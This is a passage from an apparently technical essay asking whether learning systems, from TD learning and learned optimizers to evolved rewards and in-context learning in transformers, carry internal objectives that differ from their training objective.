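Suppose that $v_1$ is too high by 1 and the other two estimates are correct. Following half the gradient of $f$ downhill would change the three values by $-1/3$, $+0.15$ and $+0.15$, whereas TD changes them by $-1/3$, $0$ and $+0.3$. Both lower $v_1$ equally, but TD adds the whole 0.3 to $v_3$, which was already correct, because it moves $v_3$ towards the inflated estimate of its successor.

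Liu and Olshevsky call an update like this a *gradient splitting*. Let $-F = Be$, and let $f = e^\top A e$ with $A$ symmetric. The update is a splitting of the gradient of $f$ if

$$B + B^\top = 2A.$$

$B$ need not be symmetric, as long as the average of $B$ and its transpose is $A$. Then $e^\top B e = e^\top A e$, so the update and half the downhill gradient make equal progress along the straight line to the minimum. They differ only in their sideways movement, and on the cycle the update's sideways movement makes the estimates spiral in towards the minimum. The formal statement assumes a chain without a fixed period, which rules out this cycle, but Liu and Olshevsky say the assumption is not crucial, and the algebra above holds without it.

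This fact about TD lets Liu and Olshevsky carry over proofs about gradient descent almost word for word and obtain better guarantees on how fast TD converges. But the agent could not be evaluating $f$ and choosing updates that score well on it, because $f$ depends on the errors, and computing those requires the true values, which the agent is still trying to find. Schaul, Antonoglou and Silver (2013), in *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization*, treated the sideways motion as a practical difficulty and imitated it in their tests of optimization algorithms by rotating the gradients.

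### Policy gradients that are not gradients

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choice probabilities directly, do not always follow a gradient. The gradient of expected discounted reward weights a decision at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, in addition to discounting the rewards that follow it. Most code leaves this weight out, so late decisions count as much as early ones. Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update is in general not the gradient of any function.

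In their example, an agent in the first state either stops or goes on to a second state, where one of two actions pays 1. Let $\sigma(\theta_1)$ be the probability that it goes on and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ the probability that it then takes the paying action, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The update is

$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

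The cross derivatives are $\gamma\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. The cause is the same as in the bandit that picks its own arms. Changing $\theta_1$ changes how often the agent reaches the second state, and the update does not include this effect.

Nota and Thomas also built a task on which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it has to favour the same action in every state. Always taking the good action gives a total reward of 99, compared with $-99$ for always taking the bad one. The good action gives more immediate reward than the bad one in the first state, but less in the second, by twice the margin. With $\gamma = 0$ the update counts only immediate reward, so the probability $p$ of the good action falls towards zero. The symmetry test can't fail with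 one parameter, and this update is exact gradient descent on $2p$, a function that nobody wrote down as an objective or would want to minimise.

All eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library leave out the extra weight, and Nota and Thomas found that only one of the eight papers behind them mentioned this. They are careful not to overextend the theorem, since many of these algorithms also change the update in other ways. Still, Wang and colleagues trained the bandit network with an actor-critic method, which is a kind of policy-gradient algorithm. If their code also left out the weight, even the outer training may not have followed the gradient of the discounted reward it was supposed to increase.

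### Natural gradient descent

Plain gradient descent depends on the choice of units. A learner that stores one of its numbers in cents instead of dollars will take a different path down the same loss, and a rule that passes the symmetry test in one set of units can fail it in another. This matters for trained networks because nobody knows in advance how a network stores its estimates. TD on the cycle fails the symmetry test in any units, because its estimates spiral towards the answer and no rescaling can remove the rotation.

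Mathematicians deal with the problem by making the measure of distance explicit. A *metric* is a symmetric matrix $M$ that gives every step $g$ a positive squared length $g^\top M g$. For steps of a given length, the steepest way down a loss $L$ is then $-M^{-1}\nabla L$, and following it is called natural gradient descent. For example, the bandit rule's average update, $\eta\,\pi_a(p_a - q_a)$, is natural gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, with a metric that gives each arm the weight $1/\pi_a$. An arm that the learner seldom pulls has a large weight, so distances in its direction are long and its estimate moves slowly.

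In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) show that some metric will do this for any rule that improves some loss. Let $g$ be the update and $y = -\nabla L$ the steepest way down in the ordinary sense. A small step along $g$ lowers $L$ if the angle between $g$ and $y$ is less than 90 degrees, so that $y^\top g > 0$. What they need is a metric with $Mg = y$, and they write one down:

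$$M = \frac{y y^\top}{y^\top g} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i u_i^\top,$$

where the vectors $u_i$ span all the directions perpendicular to $g$. Multiply by $g$, and the first term gives $y$ while the others give zero. Their job is only to make sure that every other direction has a positive length. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric that works has this form.

The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra and applies widely. The loss may rise for a while, as long as it is lower after some fixed period, because its average over that period then falls steadily. Updates can be discrete if the steps are small enough, and random if they reduce the loss on average. Shoji and colleagues mention in-context learning as a case that fits their setting, with the layers of a network in place of time. They credit earlier mathematicians with the basic idea. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems,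 Poisson systems, gradient systems* had already put systems with a steadily falling quantity into a similar common form, without reference to learning.

TD's average update on the cycle always reduces the squared distance to the true values, so it is natural gradient descent on that distance, even though it is not the gradient of any function. But when $v_1$ is too high by 1, the update points about 42 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent, so even the least distorted metric that fits has a largest eigenvalue about five times its smallest. The metric also has to change as the errors change, because no fixed metric would produce the rotation in TD's updates.

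### Why the theorem proves so little

Shoji and colleagues start from a loss that improves, and not every rule has one. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, studied networks in which some connections learn with the wrong sign, as connections in the brain sometimes appear to. Their smallest network has two weights and has to make the product $w_1w_2$ equal to a target. With a target of 1 and the sign reversed for the second weight, the rule is

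$$\dot w_1 = w_2(1 - w_1w_2), \qquad \dot w_2 = -w_1(1 - w_1w_2).$$

Under this rule $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ never changes, so the weights can only move around a circle. If both start at 0.5, they go round it forever and their product never rises above 0.25. Any function of the weights returns to its old value after each lap, so none can keep falling. Ninou and colleagues point out that the condition of the natural-gradient theorem fails here.

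Such a rule can still find the right answer from other starting points. In a larger network with 1,010 weights, reversing the sign for one of them made learning faster, apparently because the weights could escape places where ordinary gradient descent gets stuck. In other cases, reversing signs can make the weights change chaotically.

It seems fair to say that a rule which improves nothing is not a *learning* rule, and that the theorem therefore covers every learning rule. But this makes the loss a premise. If "learning" already means getting better by some measure, the theorem adds that the updates are steepest descent on that measure for a suitable notion of distance, without identifying the measure.

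Many measures can fit the same rule. For example, a rule that moves the point $(a,b) = (1,1)$ straight towards the origin lowers both $a^2 + b^2$ and $a^2 + 10b^2$. It is ordinary gradient descent on the first loss and natural gradient descent on the second, with a metric that gives $b$ ten times the weight of $a$. The two descriptions give the same update from every starting point, so more data would not help to choose between them. Both losses have their minimum at the origin, but an observer who has seen only the first half of the path could not tell even where the minimum is, because every step so far has also brought the point closer to $(-5,-5)$.

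This happens with rules that researchers study. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) analyses a model of how connections between brain cells change. It describes the same rule both as noisy gradient descent on a loss, using ordinary distances, and as a noisy form of descent on another function, using a distance suited to probabilities. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) had already warned that the metric, or measure of distance, leaves so much freedom that "the brain does gradient descent" predicts little unless something else constrains it.

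The breadth of these descriptions is a reason for caution. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) fits gradient descent, Bayesian updating and natural selection into one formula, in which a force towards improvement acts through a metric, and a bias term covers effects such as momentum. The mathematics may well be good, but fitting the formula isn't enough for having an objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. If it were, natural selection would have an explicitly represented objective, and it plainly doesn't.

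### Bayes' rule as minimisation

Zellner (1988) showed that Bayesian updating is also the solution to an optimization problem, even though it doesn't proceed by steps of descent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Zellner treated the prior and the data as input information and the updated belief as output information, and found that Bayes' rule is the procedure that loses none of the input information.

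In the form that is now common, one looks for the distribution $q$ over hypotheses $w$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[-\log P(D\mid w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P).$$

The first term is the expected misfit to the data $D$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior $P$, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as $q$ moves away from $P$. Their sum equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid D)) - \log P(D)$. Only the first part of this expression depends on $q$, so the sum is smallest when $q$ is the posterior $P(\cdot\mid D)$ given by Bayes' rule.

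For instance, suppose an arm pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, the two rates are equally likely at the start, and the first pull pays. Three possible beliefs compare as follows, measured in bits.

| Probability given to the 80% hypothesis | Expected misfit | Divergence from prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignore the payout) | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 (Bayes' rule) | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
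| 1 (jump to certainty) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

Ignoring the evidence and overreacting to it come out equally bad, and Bayes' rule strikes the balance between them.

So anything that updates its beliefs correctly reaches the same beliefs as a minimiser of $\mathcal{F}$, but it needn't calculate $\mathcal{F}$ or compare one $q$ with another. The Bayesian who keeps only two counts for each arm still arrives at the mean of the belief that minimises $\mathcal{F}$ under a uniform prior. A different program could start from a guess and lower $\mathcal{F}$ step by step until it reached the same belief. Their estimates would be identical, but only the second program searches for them. Like any inner loss, $\mathcal{F}$ doesn't determine which arm to pull.

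The description can be tested if a researcher commits to the details beforehand. If they fix a uniform prior, the estimate after one payout must be 2/3, and a network that moved to 0.9 would prove the description wrong. A researcher who leaves the prior open can usually find one that makes 0.9 the right answer. The same applies to the metric in natural gradient descent. If a researcher fits the loss and metric to half of a network's updates and uses them to predict the other half, the predictions can be wrong.

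## Can a learning rule and an objective be learned separately?

Researchers have built many systems in which they fix either the learning rule or the objective by hand and let training find the other. When they write the objective themselves, nobody has to infer it from the learner's updates. Both arrangements work, so either can be learned without the other. It is less clear how far this applies to networks in which nobody has separated the two.

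### Learned optimizers

Ordinary training changes a network's weights $\theta$ by a fixed formula, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\nabla f(\theta_t)$, where $f$ is the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the last term with the output of a second network $m$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t, \qquad (g_t, h_{t+1}) = m(\nabla f(\theta_t), h_t, \phi).$$

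The second network, a *learned optimizer*, is a small LSTM with its own weights $\phi$ and a memory $h_t$. It updates each weight of the first network separately, using the same $\phi$ for all of them but keeping a separate memory for each. At each step it receives the slope of the loss for a weight, combines it with what it has stored about that weight's earlier slopes, and outputs a number to add to the weight.

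Suppose one weight is at 1 and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. The slope is $-2$, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.2. The learned optimizer receives the same slope and may take a larger step, for instance if the last few slopes were also negative. If the loss is instead $\tfrac12(\theta+3)^2$, the slope at 1 is 4, and a working learned optimizer will move the weight down instead of up, with no change to $\phi$. The optimizer gets its target through the slopes of the loss $f$, and whoever wrote $f$ chose that target.

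Andrychowicz and colleagues also used gradient descent to find $\phi$, minimising the first network's loss summed over every step of many practice runs. They then froze $\phi$, leaving a learned learning algorithm, and tested it on new problems. It beat four standard optimizers with tuned step sizes, both on random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and at training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It still beat them when the digit network had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. An optimizer trained on some classes of photographs also transferred well to classes not used in its training.

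The learned optimizer stopped working when Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the function that each unit of the digit network applies to its input. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that the loss rises dramatically on runs much longer than 200 steps. In both cases the optimizer received the slopes of the right loss but failed to lower it, so the fault was in the learning rule, not the objective.

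Metz, Harrison and colleagues trained a much larger example, VeLO, with about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips (*VeLO*, 2022). On 83 tasks, they compared VeLO without tuning to Adam, a standard optimizer, whose step size they tuned for each task. VeLO trained faster on all 83, more than four times faster on about half, and more than sixteen times faster on about 14%. It also increased its step sizes early in a run and shrank them later, a schedule that engineers often program by hand but had not programmed into VeLO. It did worse on reinforcement learning. A simulated ant trained with VeLO learned to walk less well than with Adam, and under a second training method it never got beyond standing still.

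VeLO also shows that the separation isn't complete. Its outer training counted only the loss at the end of each run. Metz and colleagues found that this gave lower final losses than the more usual average over the run, but the resulting optimizers can leave the loss flat for a while, or even raise it. In their tests, VeLO reduced the loss steeply just before the end. It needs the length of the run to time this drop, and *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists as a caveat that users must specify the number of steps in advance. So outer training has built into $\phi$ a preference about *when* the loss should be low, which no slope contains, although what the loss measures still comes from outside.

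Hubinger and colleagues set learned optimizers like these aside as meta-optimization, and a defender of the four-step argument might do the same. The defender could say that learned optimizers are given a loss from outside, while the bandit network gets only payouts, without gradients, and has to turn them into better choices by itself. This is a fair point about the bandit network, but the defender would have to give up the general claim that *any* learned learning rule contains a learned objective, because learned optimizers are a counterexample.

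### An inherited evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had already built something close to the reverse. They simulated a population of creatures in a world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature has two small networks. An action network turns what the creature senses into a movement, and it changes during the creature's life. An evaluation network turns the same inputs into a single number, $E$, and stays as it was at birth. The learning signal is the change in that number,

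$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is what the creature senses at time $t$. If $E$ has gone up, a fixed rule makes the last action more likely in similar situations, and if $E$ has gone down it makes the action less likely. Offspring inherit the evaluation network and a starting point for the action network.

Evolution found $E$ by keeping the lineages that survived and reproduced. A creature whose $E$ rose near carnivores would learn to approach them just as quickly, using the same learning rule, and would soon die. $E$ ranks situations in the world, whereas an inner loss measures how well a prediction fits data.

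Ackley and Littman reported that learning and evolution together did better than either alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the original paper contains no measures of variation, statistical tests or learning rates. They rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps. On average, the last creature died after this many steps:

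| Version | Mean survival |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 |
| Random walk | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

The combination of evolution and learning came first again, beating learning alone by 61 steps. That lead is too large to be chance, but it is smaller than the 109 steps that learning alone gained over fixed random weights. The agents that only learned presumably followed evaluation networks that selection had not improved, so it is odd that learning helped them so much. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave selection too little time. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, and the combination again came first, with 1,277 steps against 1,149 for learning alone and 1,013 for evolution alone. So a learned evaluation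 can improve a fixed learning rule, though by less than the paper's fame might suggest.

### Rewards for limited learners

If evolution can choose what a creature learns from, the obvious best choice is fitness itself. For a learner with limited abilities this can be badly wrong. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, began a line of work on what researchers now call the optimal reward problem, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, give a general statement of it. A designer has a score $F$ for an agent's whole history $h$. The agent $G(R)$ learns and plans using an internal reward $R$, which the designer may choose from a set $\mathcal{R}$. The best choice in an environment $M$ is

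$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid h \sim \langle G(R), M\rangle\right].$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the designer's own reward, $R^*$ can't do worse than that reward, because the designer could always choose it instead. Experiments have to determine whether another reward in $\mathcal{R}$ does strictly better.

Sorg and colleagues tested this on a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's score is the number of worms eaten. In one experiment the bird can't see the worm until it is standing on it. It plans far ahead, but with a poor model of the world, which treats what the bird observes now as all there is to know and so keeps no record of the corridors it has already checked. The available rewards have the form

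$$R = \beta_E\,[\text{has just eaten}] + \beta_c\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term pays the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
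| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that tried to maximise worms did about 700 times worse than a bird that moved at random, probably because a new worm never appears where the bird ate the last one. Its model predicts worms where it once found one, so it keeps going back. Each failure lowers its estimated chance of finding a worm there, but never to zero, and the actions it hasn't tried look worthless. The unbounded agent has a better model, which tracks the places it has checked since its last meal.

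The internal reward that led the bird to eat the most worms had $\beta_E = 0.147$ and $\beta_c = 0.989$. With those weights, the bird receives 0.89 for repeating an action after ten steps, about six times as much as for a meal. This reward gives little weight to eating worms and instead encourages systematic exploration, which this planner lacks.

In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Rewards that differed from the designer's helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. They made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, since it acted randomly whatever the reward. They also didn't help a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an unbounded agent gains nothing from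 a reward that differs from the designer's.

So the internal reward differed from the outer criterion because the difference served that criterion. Nothing had gone wrong in the search, and the environment had not changed since. By contrast, an agent trained in the mazes with red doors might pick up the wrong goal by accident.

### Learned losses and update targets

Later work moved from choosing a couple of reward weights to training whole networks that compute the loss. In MetaGenRL, which Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, presents as learning with "neural objectives", one network supplies a loss $L_\alpha$ and an agent with weights $\theta$ follows its gradient. Outer training then adjusts $\alpha$ so that the updated agent does better at its task. Simplified to one step, with $J$ for the agent's expected reward, this is

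$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_\alpha(\theta), \qquad \text{with } \alpha \text{ adjusted to increase } J(\theta').$$

According to Kirsch, the algorithms that MetaGenRL discovers perform well on a diverse set of robotic control tasks. Kirsch also notes that such methods still depend on many human-designed parts that training cannot change, including backpropagation, which computes the gradients. Training therefore finds the loss, but engineers still supply most of the learning rule.

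A learned loss needn't resemble the reward it helps to maximize. Let $J = -(\theta-2)^2$, so that 2 is the best value, and start at $\theta = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$. Using $-J$ itself as the loss takes $\theta$ to 0.4 in one step, while using $\tfrac12(\theta-20)^2$ takes it straight to 2. If outer training evaluates only single steps, it will select the second loss, although its minimum is at 20. But if the learner continues, $\theta$ goes to 3.8 and eventually to 20, where $J$ is $-324$, compared with $-4$ at the start. The loss suits a learner limited to one step, and it becomes harmful when somebody removes that limit without choosing a new loss. The bird's reward might have the same defect. A much better planner with that reward would have good reason to tour the grid and treat worms as an occasional extra.

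Other systems learn the *target* of an update, which in temporal-difference learning is $G = r + \gamma v_{s'}$. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) observes that the choice of $G$ largely determines the objective in most deep reinforcement learning. It replaces the formula for $G$ with a neural network and trains it while the agent learns.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) left even more to be learned, including what the agent predicts. Their method finds an update rule, Learned Policy Gradient, that determines both these predictions and how the agent learns from them. They report that the method discovered its own alternative to value estimates and its own form of bootstrapping, which means using current predictions as targets for other predictions. They trained the rule only on toy environments,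 but it achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari games.

In Learned Policy Gradient, the reward still comes from the environment, so the system has not invented its own objective. The game's designers decide which events earn reward, and the discovered rule determines how an agent learns from that reward. In that respect, Learned Policy Gradient resembles a learned optimizer more than it resembles the bird. It does make an agent's expectations harder to interpret. With temporal-difference learning, a researcher can look up the value estimate for a state and know roughly what it means. A prediction that outer training invented has no predefined meaning, so researchers have to infer one from how the agent uses it.

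### The comparison with evolution

Writers on learned objectives often use humans as an example. Natural selection favours reproduction, but people care about food, company and music, and many use contraception. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes two loops. A slow outer loop, such as death or reproductive success, measures what matters but provides little information at a time. The essay compares it to running a business where the only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information for billions of decisions. The outer loop therefore shapes a fast inner loop that learns efficiently from a substitute measure, which may be misguided. The essay quotes the psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, who held that organisms carry out adaptations and do not maximise fitness as such.

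Curiosity fits the account well. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. They conclude that evolution built this motive in because exploring helped animals reproduce. Another explanation is that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much experience of this kind. Singh and colleagues see no sharp line between curiosity and hunger, which differ only in how directly they are connected to fitness. The bird's bonus for unfamiliar actions is indirectly connected to getting worms in much the same way.

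This makes it plausible that an outer process can produce a learner with a different objective, and that there can be a good reason for this. The comparison is weaker for gradient descent, which may not do the same inside a network.

An animal can't observe its own fitness, because much of it depends on descendants who live after the animal has died. An animal that learns during its lifetime therefore needs a substitute to learn from. The bandit network doesn't, because it receives its payouts on every pull and the outer criterion is essentially their sum. A network could need a substitute on tasks where rewards are rare or late, which was one of Demski's reasons for thinking that a network might develop an internal reward signal. Even then, the substitute might follow the outer criterion closely. For example, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a reward function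 under which learning would maximise evolutionary fitness.

The human case also makes it hard to distinguish what trains a learner from what the learner pursues. The bird predicts the internal reward that each plan will bring and picks the best plan, so the reward is its inner goal. Ackley and Littman's creatures only map sensations to movements, and the evaluation network adjusts this mapping afterwards. People seem to be a mixture of the two. Pain trains a child to keep away from a hot stove, and the child may also plan to avoid pain, but someone can spend years pursuing a chess title that no gene specifies. If Barnett is right that people rarely score their options against an explicit function, human evolution provides better evidence about inherited reward signals than about inherited goals.

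Critics of the comparison also point out that the human genome, at around six billion bits, is too small to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to work indirectly, through rough wiring, learning rules and reward signals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight of a network directly. If the network pulls the wrong arm, training can change the weights that led to that pull without first going through an inherited evaluation.

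A defender can answer that the bird's reward diverged because the bird was limited, not because the designers couldn't control its behaviour directly, and that a network with 48 units is limited too. This answer is only partly convincing, because Sorg and colleagues gave their bird a planner that already had a place for a reward, and their result concerns which reward to put there. The bandit network uses a single set of weights to take in payouts and pick arms. Nobody set aside a part of it to hold an evaluation, so training would have to produce both that part and the evaluation.

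## Do transformers that learn in context minimise an internal loss?

A network may need a much simpler mechanism to minimise an inner loss than to evaluate outcomes internally. With the right weights, a single simplified transformer layer makes exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent on squared error would produce. Small networks trained on suitable problems end up with very nearly those weights. It is much less clear whether language models, most of which are transformers, do anything similar.

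### Attention as a gradient step

A transformer represents each piece of its input, or token, as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, each token takes in information from the others. The layer multiplies every token by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the other token's value it receives. Standard attention first puts these inner products through the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. *Linear* self-attention skips this step, so the layer simply adds

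$$P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

to a token with query $q$, where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values and $P$ is one more learned matrix.

Suppose the input contains $N$ worked examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, followed by an input $x_q$ with no label. One way to predict the missing label is to fit a linear model with weights $w$ by lowering the squared error on the examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

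At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

The last expression is linear self-attention, with the inputs as keys, the labels as values, $x_q$ as the query and $\eta/N$ in place of $P$.

For example, suppose the input $(1,0)$ has the label 2 and $(0,1)$ has the label $-1$, the step size is 1, and the query is $(1,1)$. One step of gradient descent moves $w$ from zero to $(1, -0.5)$, which predicts $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and lowers the loss from 1.25 to 0.3125. In the attention layer, the query has an inner product of 1 with each key, so the layer adds the values 2 and $-1$ and halves the result, also giving 0.5. It does this without computing $w$ or the loss.

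*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this construction that works for several successive layers. Each layer also updates the worked examples by subtracting the new $w$'s prediction from each label. The labels 2 and $-1$ become 1 and $-0.5$, the part not yet fitted. A second layer with the same weights partly fits this remainder and adds 0.25 to the prediction, for a total of 0.75. Two steps of gradient descent also give 0.75, and further steps approach the best fit, which predicts 1.

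### What training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the question of which learning rules a transformer can represent separately from the question of when a trained one carries out a learning algorithm.

To test the second, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear self-attention on small regression problems. Each problem had ten examples with ten-number inputs, and a new random linear function generated its labels without noise. Outer training minimised the squared error of the final prediction. They then used 10,000 new problems to compare the trained layer with a hand-built one that had the best step size they could find.

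The two layers made almost identical predictions, and their predictions responded in almost the same way to changes in the query. The second comparison is more informative because, for a given set of examples, the layer's prediction is a linear function of the query, and its response to changes therefore shows the whole fitted model. The weights also matched. After correcting for a difference in scale, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones and got a layer that performed just as well.

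Both layers also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training, because their step size was fixed. In the example above, tripling the first input to $(3,0)$ would make a step of size 1 change its prediction from 0 to 9, although its label is 2. Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, which training had never required. After they damped the updates, the error fell just as it did under repeated gradient descent.

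This is strong evidence about one layer, but the result is less surprising than it may seem. A single layer of linear self-attention can do very little, and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best in-context learner for such a layer. So training found the best thing the layer could do, which can also be described without gradient descent. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) compares transformers with several simple methods on the same kind of problem, and one of these methods does the same calculation as the gradient step. It averages the products $y_i x_i$ to estimate the weights $w$, then takes the inner product of that estimate with the query. This method makes sense without any loss, because the average of $y_i x_i$ is a fair estimate of the true weights when the inputs are spread evenly in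 all directions with unit variance.

Deeper networks depart from plain gradient descent. Two passes through a trained linear layer gave better predictions than two gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs are large more than the others. With $\gamma = 0.1$, two perpendicular inputs of lengths 2 and 1 end up with lengths 1.2 and 0.9, so one step size suits both better than before.

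To match a five-layer transformer with separate weights in each layer, GD++ needed a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but simply averaging the weights no longer preserved performance. The agreement was looser with softmax attention and the other standard parts of a transformer. Ten adjustable numbers make a match easier to achieve, so the evidence is weaker here than for one layer. But GD++ still lowers the squared error on the examples, so depth changed the learning rule and not the proposed loss.

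Von Oswald and colleagues also tried problems that no linear model can solve, such as fitting sine waves. For these, a fully connected network first transformed the examples, and the attention layer fitted a linear model to the result. In another test, they put each input and its label into separate tokens, as in normal text. A two-layer network learned to copy each label next to its input in its first layer. That left only one layer for learning from the examples, so the network matched one gradient step instead of two. They expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

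### From regression to predicting sequences

A network trained only on regression problems can be expected to learn regression. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models are trained. Each sequence followed a point that moved by the same rule at every step, plus noise, and every sequence had a new rule. To predict well, the network had to work out the rule from the sequence itself.

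Suppose the rule is a quarter turn, and the sequence so far is $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$. Each consecutive pair is an example of the rule, with one point as the input and the next as the label. The misfit of a candidate rule $\Phi$ to the first $t$ points is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

One gradient step of size 1 from $\Phi = 0$ gives

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

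which is exactly a quarter turn, and it correctly predicts $(0,-1)$ as the next point. Real sequences are noisier and have more dimensions, so one step is usually not enough.

To learn in this way, a network must first pair each point with the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for this with linear probes, simple decoders trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In a trained network, a probe could recover the previous point almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Some sequences showed only part of the system's state, so predicting the next point required a longer history. Networks trained on these sequences carried forward about four earlier points instead of one.

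A trained network with a single layer of linear attention again carried out one gradient step almost exactly. A six-layer version was harder to interpret. Its weights had so much structure that 16 numbers could stand in for the 3,200 in each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy, but von Oswald and colleagues could not match the resulting formula exactly to their proposed algorithm. They used two more probes instead. One recovered the next point from each layer's activations, and it became more accurate with depth. The other recovered

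$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\right)^{-1}s_t,$$

where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier points. A network needs this quantity if it is to reach the best fit in one step, because it corrects for the uneven spread of the inputs. This probe also improved with depth.

The first probe is weak evidence, since any deep network that ends with a good prediction probably has a rough version of that prediction halfway through. The second is more specific, because a network that only compared the current point with similar earlier ones would have no obvious use for the corrected input. But a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use, so neither result proves that the layers carry out this algorithm.

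Standard transformers with softmax attention gave similar results. For sequences with enough dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues could replace any attention layer after the first with a linear one and lose little accuracy. A seven-layer network predicted about as well as seven steps of their algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm to give the best predictions rather than to match the network, so the agreement is more convincing than it was for GD++, although two methods can have similar errors and still work differently inside.

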